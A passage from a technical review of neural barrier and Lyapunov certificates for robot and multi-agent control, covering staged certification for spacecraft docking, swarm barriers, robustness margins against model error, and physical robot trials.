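Many safety problems in robotics fall outside the class. An obstacle in the middle of a room is not an upper-closed unsafe set, because a robot that moves far enough past it is safe again. The proofs also cover only the time steps, so the system could in principle become unsafe between them.

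The method needs a simulator that can start from any state, though not the system's equations. This is easy in software, but nobody can set a real motorway to a density of 40 in every segment to see what happens next. Zero loss counts as a proof only if the system is monotone, which must be known from the physics because no finite number of queries can confirm it.

Alavi and colleagues argue that monotonicity costs little generality, because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. The usual construction tracks a lower and an upper bound for each variable, which doubles the dimension. Doubling is affordable when the cost grows linearly, but the bounds can become useless. Consider a simple rotation:

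x₁ → x₁ + 0.1x₂, x₂ → x₂ − 0.1x₁.

Raising x₁ lowers the next x₂, so the system is not monotone, and the embedding has to use the lower bound on x₁ to compute the upper bound on the next x₂. If both variables start with equally wide ranges, the ranges grow by 10% at every step and are about 117 times as wide after 50 steps, while the actual distance between two trajectories grows by only 28%. A safe rotating system can therefore look unsafe after embedding, and drones, spacecraft and pendulums all have motions of this kind. Alavi and colleagues test no embedded system, so the claim of generality remains theoretical.

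### A proof in stages

Mandal and colleagues instead divide the task into stages, without changing the number of variables. Their system is a spacecraft docking in two dimensions. It has the same four state variables and speed limit as the competition's unsolved benchmark, and its thrust is limited to 1 newton in each direction.

Ordinary training produced controllers that docked well but were not reliably safe. Across 4,000 simulated runs, a controller with two layers of 32 neurons always docked but was safe in only 5% of runs. A controller with 64 neurons per layer was safe in every run, and one with 200 per layer was safe in 92%.

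Mandal and colleagues then trained smaller controllers together with a certificate that proves both safety and arrival. The certificate V must be at most 1 on the starting states and slightly higher on every unsafe state. From any state outside the goal where V ≤ 1, it must fall by at least a fixed small amount at each step. Since V cannot fall forever, the craft must eventually reach its goal. They used counterexample-guided training, in which the verifier Marabou found violations and states near each one were added to the data.

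Mandal and colleagues fixed the value of V by hand inside the goal and the unsafe set, so the network had to learn V only for the states in between. For starting positions within 2 metres of the target along each axis, all five runs with this change succeeded, in about two hours on average, whereas all five runs without it failed to finish within 12 hours.

Even so, a single certificate reached only 3 metres, and only in two of five runs. At 4 metres every run timed out. The solution was to use the region already certified as the goal of the next stage. A second controller only has to bring the craft from 4 metres into the region where the first certificate applies, and the first controller then takes over. This worked in all five runs and took 1.8 hours on average, including the first stage. With five stages, ending at 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 metres, the certified square grew to 11 metres in each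 direction.

The reported total for the five stages is 5.7 hours, which counts only the fastest of five runs at each stage. This is a reasonable estimate of the waiting time if there are enough computers to do the five runs in parallel, but the total computation was considerably larger. Mandal and colleagues chose the intermediate squares by hand and left a general rule to future work.

Using stages simplifies each certificate, but every check still covers four dimensions, so the method helps with large regions but not with many state variables. The certified region is also still small for this problem, since the competition starts the spacecraft in a region whose nearest corner is about 99 metres away.

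### One barrier for many agents

A group of 1,024 robots with four state variables each has 4,096 variables, far more than any general checker can handle. Because a robot can only hit something nearby, *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) trains one barrier function, h, that all the robots, or *agents*, share. For each agent, h depends only on the agent itself and anything within its sensing range. The barrier and the controller are graph neural networks, which accept any number of neighbours, so they can be trained with eight agents and used with a thousand.

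The controller learns to imitate a safety filter that solves one quadratic program for all agents at once, which is practical only during training. In the tests, a central filter with a hand-designed barrier required too much computation beyond 32 agents, whereas the learned controller needs only local information.

Zhang, So and colleagues prove that a valid barrier of this kind guarantees safety for any number of agents. The main difficulty is that h could jump when a neighbour enters or leaves the sensing range. The theorem therefore requires a neighbour's influence on h to fade smoothly to zero at the edge of the range. Their network weights each neighbour using a softmax function, whose outputs are never exactly zero, although in simulation they get very close to zero near the edge.

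A larger gap is that nobody has shown the learned barrier to be valid. The theorem removes the total number of agents from the problem, but one agent can still have many neighbours. The agents have a radius of 0.05 and a sensing range of 0.5, so in the plane about 90 neighbours fit within range of one agent. Each agent has four state variables, so a full check would have to cover more than 360 dimensions, and more still because the neighbours react to their own neighbours. Zhang, So and colleagues call formal verification of their networks "difficult, if not impossible". The evidence for safety therefore comes from simulated runs.

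The safety rate is the share of agents that never collide during a run of 4,096 time steps. With more than 1,000 agents, it stayed above 80%. That is better than the other methods tested but far from safe in the ordinary sense, since at 80% about 200 of 1,024 agents collide.

Crowding, more than the number of agents, explains these collisions. The agents in this test shared a fixed space, so adding agents made it more crowded. For the planar double integrator, 1,024 agents in a square with sides of 8 make 16 agents per unit of area, compared with 0.5 in training. In another test with the same number of state variables, Zhang, So and colleagues put 1,024 agents into a square with sides of 32, or one agent per unit of area, and added 128 obstacles. Over 98% of the agents reached their goals without a collision.

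Crowding also causes deadlocks, in which agents block each other and stop. The share of agents that reach their goals falls as density rises. With a reinforcement-learning method, that share stays near 100%, but agents collide more often. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) still uses GCBF+ as its low-level controller, but omits obstacles from its scaling tests because deadlocks are a known problem.

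Another successor, *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025), builds geometric symmetry into the barrier. Rotating the whole scene, for example, does not change the danger, and a network with this property built in does not have to learn it from additional examples. This should make training more efficient, but it does not supply the missing proof.

Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, offer formal guarantees. They combine barriers that follow the structure of the network with a safety layer that uses a model to predict the agents' motion. Agents can join or leave the group, and if a change makes the system temporarily unsafe, the method guarantees that the system can recover. This is weaker than guaranteeing that the system is never unsafe, but it is useful because a new arrival can put a group into an unsafe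 configuration that no controller could have prevented. They tested the method in simulation and on a platoon of miniature race cars, a much smaller system than the simulated swarms of GCBF+.

### Equal dimensions, unequal difficulty

The number of state variables alone is a poor measure of difficulty, even when the method and kind of task stay the same. Kong and colleagues needed 9,227 regions to certify a pendulum with two state variables, but only 7,319 for geometric Brownian motion with three. When a controller also had to be trained, the XV-15 took almost six times as long as the chaotic Lorenz system, which also has three variables. In the monotone study, a system of 1,000 ribosome sites took 18 times as long as one of 13,659 oscillators, because the program had to look 5,000 steps ahead instead of two.

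The connections between variables matter more than their number. Ten identical pendulums that do not affect each other have 20 state variables, yet a proof for one covers all ten. The proof for an aircraft with only six state variables cannot be divided this way if every variable affects every other.

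## From simulated models to physical machines

Simulated systems, like the systems in proofs, follow their equations exactly. A physical robot follows them only approximately, so even a valid barrier can fail on the robot it was designed for. In addition, most robots that have run learned barriers used only candidate barriers, which had not been proved valid.

### What the equations leave out

The simplest source of error is a wrong parameter. The mass approaching a wall has a maximum acceleration of 1, but a load that makes it 11% heavier reduces full braking to 0.9. If the loaded mass starts at the edge of the safe set, at a distance of 2 and a speed of 2, it hits the wall at a speed of about 0.63, although the barrier is valid for the lighter mass. The error in acceleration is proportional to the input, so it is half as large at half braking. According to *designing safe and reliable autonomous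 systems*, a text on the website of MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, errors in mass or friction are often multiplicative in this way, whereas robust versions of MPC typically allow only for additive errors.

Motors also cause differences between the model and the real robot. In many robot models, the controller sets the speed directly, but a real motor needs time to change it. If the controller commands a speed reduction of Δv and the motor decelerates at a rate a, the robot travels Δv²/(2a) further than the model predicts. A reduction of 0.75 m/s at 2 m/s² adds 14 cm. Tyres also slip in turns, which takes the robot off its predicted path.

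Cameras and laser scanners measure positions with noise and some delay. If a robot and a pedestrian approach each other at 2 m/s, the gap between them shrinks by 20 cm during a delay of 0.1 seconds. A digital controller holds each input constant until its next update, while the CBF condition assumes continuous correction. Other people and vehicles may also depart from the model, for example when a pedestrian turns more sharply than it allows. Someone may come into view so close to the robot that no admissible input satisfies the barrier condition.

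### How an error uses up the margin

Suppose that the real motion is x′ = f(x) + g(x)u + d, where the error d has length at most δ, and that the slope of h has length at most L. The error can then change the rate of h by at most Lδ. A filter that enforces the usual condition on the model, with α(h) = γh, therefore guarantees only

h′ ≥ −γh − Lδ

on the real machine. At the edge of the safe set, h can fall at a rate of Lδ. Once h is negative, the term −γh becomes positive and works against the fall, so h never drops below −Lδ/γ. An engineer who knows δ can remove the dip by demanding an extra Lδ from the filter's condition, or can accept the dip and enlarge the obstacles to make room for it.

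Both remedies need spare control input, and the mass has none when it is already braking fully. On the edge of its safe set at v = −2, the slope of h = p − v²/2 with respect to v is 2 and the weak brakes cause an error of 0.1, so h falls at a rate of 0.2. The engineer therefore has to use a smaller safe set, with h = p − v²/1.8, which assumes the weaker brakes.

### Certificates with room for error

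Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, build this kind of margin into training. They work in discrete time steps and use the same type of certificate V as Mandal and colleagues did for docking, which falls by at least a fixed amount ε at every step until the system reaches its goal. If the real next state lies within a distance δ of the predicted one, V still falls by at least

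ε − Lδ,

so the certificate tolerates any error smaller than ε/L. With ε = 0.01 and L = 2, for example, each next state may be off by almost 0.005. The error may change from step to step, so the result covers gusts of wind as well as a wrong mass, provided that the engineer knows a bound on their effect. Multiplying V by ten gains nothing, because it multiplies both ε and L by ten. Training has to make V flatter relative to its decrease.

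Wang and colleagues tried three ways to do this. The first searches around each predicted next state for the point where V is highest and penalises any violation there, though the search may miss the worst point. The second adds Lδ to the decrease required at each training state. The third penalises an upper bound on L for the whole network, which is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. This bound is rigorous but often loose, because the direction one layer stretches most may be one the next layer shrinks.

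In simulations of a pendulum and a two-dimensional docking problem, the certified error bound grew by up to 4.6 times and the success rate under strong perturbations by up to 2.4 times, compared with training that ignores errors. Anyone using such a certificate on a real machine still has to find out how large δ is.

A single δ for all states is also crude, since air drag and tyre slip grow with speed. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) let the bound depend on the state and tested their method on six simulated systems. They use the learned functions to prove that a system settles at its target, which is different from proving that it avoids an unsafe set.

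*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses reinforcement learning against an adversary that chooses the disturbance. On a simulated pendulum with an unknown sideways force, the learned safe set came close to the largest possible under that force. The hand-designed barrier from the original benchmark was not valid in this test because that benchmark had no input limit. The method also kept a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables safe as it walked forward under adversarial disturbances.

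Errors in sensing need a margin too. If the controller's estimate of the state is off by at most e, the true value of h may be up to Le lower than the computed one. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) combined this margin with one for errors in the dynamics in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*. They train the barrier on recordings of safe behavior by an expert, such as a human driver, and require the barrier condition to hold for every motion and state that the error bounds allow. Their theorem shows that the learned barrier is valid if the recordings are dense enough and the functions involved are smooth enough.

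The method was tested with camera images in CARLA, a driving simulator. The theorem assumes that each measurement corresponds to exactly one state and that the error in recovering this state has a known bound. A camera on a real road would often break the first assumption, because two stretches of motorway can look the same. A sequence of images helps recover speed, but the error bound still has to cover fog, glare and dirt on the lens if the car is to drive in those conditions.

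### New obstacle layouts and held inputs

Bhave and Khound (2026), in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, study when a barrier trained once can be reused for a new arrangement of obstacles. Their network takes the machine's state relative to a single obstacle, and on a new map the filter evaluates the network once for each obstacle. They tested the method only in simulation and did not transfer barriers from one machine to another.

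The relative state must contain enough information to predict its own rate of change, or at least to bound the part it cannot predict. For example, a small aircraft moving in a vertical plane can brake only by cutting its thrust when it approaches an obstacle from below, so gravity sets its maximum deceleration. When it approaches from above, it can brake with its thrust. A network that receives the obstacle's distance and speed but not its direction cannot distinguish the two cases. In a test with fast approaches from below, braking alone could have prevented a collision in 65 runs. The aircraft collided in 16 of these runs when the network did not receive the direction, and in 5 when it did.

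Bhave and Khound estimated validity by sampling near the edge of the safe set. For a double integrator, they drew small boxes at random and certified the barrier condition on 99.36% of them, with a 95% lower confidence bound of 98.91%. For the planar aircraft, they certified 96.85%, with a lower bound of 95.98%. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, they checked individual states instead of boxes, and 99.98% passed, with a lower bound of 99.90%. Like the validity scores discussed earlier, these percentages do not show whether trajectories reach the remaining states.

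The same experiments also measure the effect of holding the input constant between updates, because the simulated quadrotor obeyed the equations that the filter used. The filter updated its input every 0.05 seconds, and between updates the barrier could fall faster than the continuous-time condition allows. In each set of 288 runs, between one and seven entered the 40 cm buffer around an obstacle, by up to 25 cm. With only the barrier and the quadratic program, 5 of 576 runs from rest ended in a collision.

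Bhave and Khound then added a program that simulates each proposed input before applying it and switches to safer inputs, or to braking, if the barrier would become negative. With this check, none of the 576 runs collided. Half of the runs used maps from the controller's development, and the 288 runs on new maps give an upper bound of 1% on the collision rate. When the check ran without a barrier, 10 to 23 of 288 runs collided. However, a hand-designed high-order barrier with the longer version of the check also had no collisions in runs that started from rest.

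A safety filter that updates too slowly can fail on a physical robot. In *Layered Safety* (2026), experimenters rolled dodgeballs at a Unitree Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot. A filter that planned ahead but updated slowly failed all 10 trials. Combining it with a fast filter gave the highest success rate, both on the Go2 and on a humanoid robot that had to avoid a yoga ball rolling at 1.1 m/s. The study is about filter timing rather than learning barriers, but a learned barrier in a slow filter would have the same problem.

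### Tests on physical robots

Derajić and colleagues ran their VertexCBF barrier on a delivery robot among pedestrians. In *CN-CBF* (2026), Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig had already tested a related barrier on a delivery robot and a small quadrotor. *ORN-CBF* (2025), from the same group, covers a ground robot among stationary obstacles. In *Neural Barriers* (2026), Pan, Catellani and colleagues flew a quadrotor in artificial wind. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a Go2 robot crossing a slippery ramp.

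| Test | Model used for the barrier or filter | Physical trials | Outcome | What the theory proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VertexCBF, delivery robot | unicycle relative to a pedestrian | 10 | no collision | learned set excludes modelled collisions |
| CN-CBF, delivery robot | unicycle relative to a pedestrian | no count given | no collision | same |
| CN-CBF, quadrotor | double integrator in a plane | no count given | no collision with five moving drones | same |
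| ORN-CBF, ground robot | Dubins car | 10 | all successful | same |
| Neural Barriers, quadrotor in wind | double integrator with a learned correction | 5 per controller | barrier negative 0.4–1.4% of the time | safety with a set probability, under smoothness assumptions |
| Probabilistic CBF, Go2 on a ramp | assumed equations with random disturbances | 5 | 4 successful | safety in probability |

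The guarantee in the first four rows is weak. The form of these networks keeps modelled collisions out of the learned set, but it does not prove that the robot can stay in that set. Derajić therefore calls the learned functions "barrier candidates" in his dissertation.

In each trial of the VertexCBF test, one or two pedestrians deliberately walked into the robot's path. By the zero-failure formula, ten trials without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26% in such encounters. The same barrier had a false-safe rate of 0.16% in simulation. A false-safe rate is slightly different from a collision rate, but confirming a collision rate that low on the physical robot would take nearly 1,900 encounters without a collision.

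In the plotted trial, the barrier's value stayed close to zero and dipped slightly below it while the pedestrians passed. The robot had left its learned safe set but still had some margin before a collision, because the training had assumed radii 5 cm larger than the real ones for both the robot and the pedestrians. If the position measurements were exact, the robot and a pedestrian could touch only once the barrier fell below −0.10 metres. With the filter's γ of 2.8 and a slope L of 1, as for plain distance, the inequality h′ ≥ −γh − Lδ implies that this would require a velocity error δ of more than 0.28 m/s, which is large for a robot moving at walking pace.

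Derajić and colleagues attribute the dips to tyre slip, motor dynamics, and noisy and delayed perception. They rule out a lack of admissible inputs because a slack variable kept the quadratic program solvable throughout. But the slack variable keeps it solvable even when no admissible input satisfies the barrier condition, so confirming their explanation would require a record of the slack.

CN-CBF uses simple models, in which the delivery robot can switch at once to any speed between 0.25 and 1 m/s, and pedestrians keep a constant speed and turn at no more than 0.35 radians per second. A grid-based solver computes the value function for one robot and one pedestrian in about ten seconds, and a network learns it in under six minutes. At run time, the filter evaluates the network for each pedestrian and combines the results with a smooth version of the minimum. On the physical robot, the barrier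 again took small negative values, but a buffer around the pedestrians again prevented a collision.

The quadrotor was a palm-sized Crazyflie. Its model leaves out tilt and allows speeds and accelerations of up to 2 m/s and 2 m/s² along each axis. With the learned barrier, the quadrotor avoided five other moving drones, while two filters with hand-designed barriers each led to a collision. The comparison does not isolate the effect of learning, because the hand-designed methods used a separate barrier for each obstacle and CN-CBF used a single combined one. It is also unclear how often each method would succeed in repeated tests. Derajić and colleagues write that the form of their network does not certify safety when the model or the perception is wrong.

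ORN-CBF offers a better comparison, with ten runs per method among randomly placed obstacles. The training data were entirely synthetic. Two versions of the learned filter succeeded in all ten runs, and the three other methods succeeded in two, four and seven. Ten runs are enough to show that a method with ten successes is better than one with four, but not that it is better than one with seven. If two equally good methods had three failures in total, all three would fall on a particular one of them about one time in ten.

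### When the disturbance is large

The ramp and wind trials tested the model more severely. The ramp course was 3 metres long and 1 metre wide, with a sideways slope and slippery plates, and the Go2 was supposed to cross it at 1 m/s. The robot consistently slid out of the safe set, both without a filter and with one that assumed no disturbance. A filter that allowed for random disturbances succeeded in four of five runs. External cameras measured the robot's position, so poor sensing is an unlikely explanation for the failures. With so few runs, the 95% upper bound on that filter's failure rate is 66%, but the contrast between the filters is still good evidence that an ordinary barrier condition can fail on a real machine because it leaves out a disturbance.

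Pan and colleagues try to learn the disturbance during flight. A network estimates the difference between the drone's predicted and actual motion. It keeps training in the background and is updated about twice a second. Conformal prediction uses the network's recent errors, giving the newest the most weight, to compute an interval that should contain the true difference. The safety filter runs 100 times a second and assumes the worst difference in this interval. While the network is still inaccurate, the interval is wide and the drone keeps its distance, but it can fly closer as the predictions improve.

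A 38-gram Crazyflie flew a figure of eight past two obstacles while fans produced wind of 7.6 m/s. The barrier required the drone to stay at least 1 metre horizontally from each obstacle's centre. The table shows averages over five trials.

| Filter | Time with a negative barrier | Average distance to the obstacle's surface |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case filter, no wind | 0% | 0.13 m |
| Worst-case filter | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
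| Two adaptive filters with a fixed form of error | 53% | 0.06 m |
| Neural, learning starts after 4 s of data | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Neural, learning starts after 20 s of data | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Neural, trained beforehand on 150 s of flight | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| Neural, trained beforehand on 300 s of flight | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

The neural filters were far safer than the two adaptive ones, which assume the error has a particular mathematical form. However, the worst-case filter, which does not learn the disturbance, violated the barrier least. Learning let the drone fly closer to the obstacles but led to more violations. After the second round of pretraining, the drone flew closer on average and violated the barrier more than three times as often as after the first. When learning began after only 4 seconds of data, the lowest barrier value averaged −0.23, or about 12 cm inside the 1-metre limit.

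Pan and colleagues say their method guarantees safety at all times with a set probability, which was 90% in the wind test. But that is the probability that the interval contains the true disturbance at a single moment. In a 150-second flight, the filter solves its problem 15,000 times, so the disturbance could lie outside the interval 1,500 times without contradicting the 90% figure. The flights also used an approximate interval that depends on noisy estimates of acceleration. Pan and colleagues prove a bound for a wider interval, but in one simulated test the wider interval increased the average distance from the obstacle from 0.16 to 1.10 metres.

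### Tolerance or generous margins

A hopeful reading of the robot trials is that rough models are good enough. Barriers from models with three to five state variables worked on a delivery robot with slipping wheels and delayed perception, and on a quadrotor whose tilt the model ignored. *ORN-CBF* used no real data in training. Results from a much more detailed simulator can carry over too. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a Go2 had to jump over a 25 cm gap, land, and stay safe afterwards. In 1,000 simulated episodes per method, the filter succeeded significantly more often than two alternatives, and the physical robot then reproduced the successful jump. This task is harder to pass by caution alone, because a robot cannot stop halfway through a jump.

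A more sceptical reading is that most of these machines were slow and had room to spare. The delivery robot's model has a top speed of 1 m/s, and VertexCBF's enlarged radii add 10 cm, which can absorb a good deal of slip and delay at such speeds. But the extra distance due to a slow motor grows with the square of the speed change. At the same deceleration of 2 m/s², it is 14 cm for a reduction of 0.75 m/s and 14 metres for one of 7.5 m/s. Slightly larger radii could not cover that distance for a car, so the model used for its barrier would have to include the brakes.

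The sceptical reading fits the wheeled robots better, because the barrier became negative in both tests with pedestrians and the researchers credit the buffer with preventing a collision. These trials show that the filters tolerate errors of about the size their designers expected. The ordinary filter failed on the ramp, where it made no allowance for the disturbance. The two adaptive filters adjusted to the wind but assumed the wrong form of error, and they violated the barrier about half the time.

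Trials would be more informative if they were designed to find the point of failure. First, the task must be one that the robot would fail without the filter. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) uses a suitable task for a Unitree G1 humanoid. In each of ten fixed layouts, a bin stands close enough to the direct path to the goal that the unfiltered robot should walk into it. Experimenters could then raise the speed or shrink the buffer until collisions begin, recording the model error throughout. For the VertexCBF robot, halving the total buffer to 5 cm would halve the tolerable velocity error to 0.14 m/s under the same assumptions. It would be safer to test this prediction with padded dummies in place of pedestrians.
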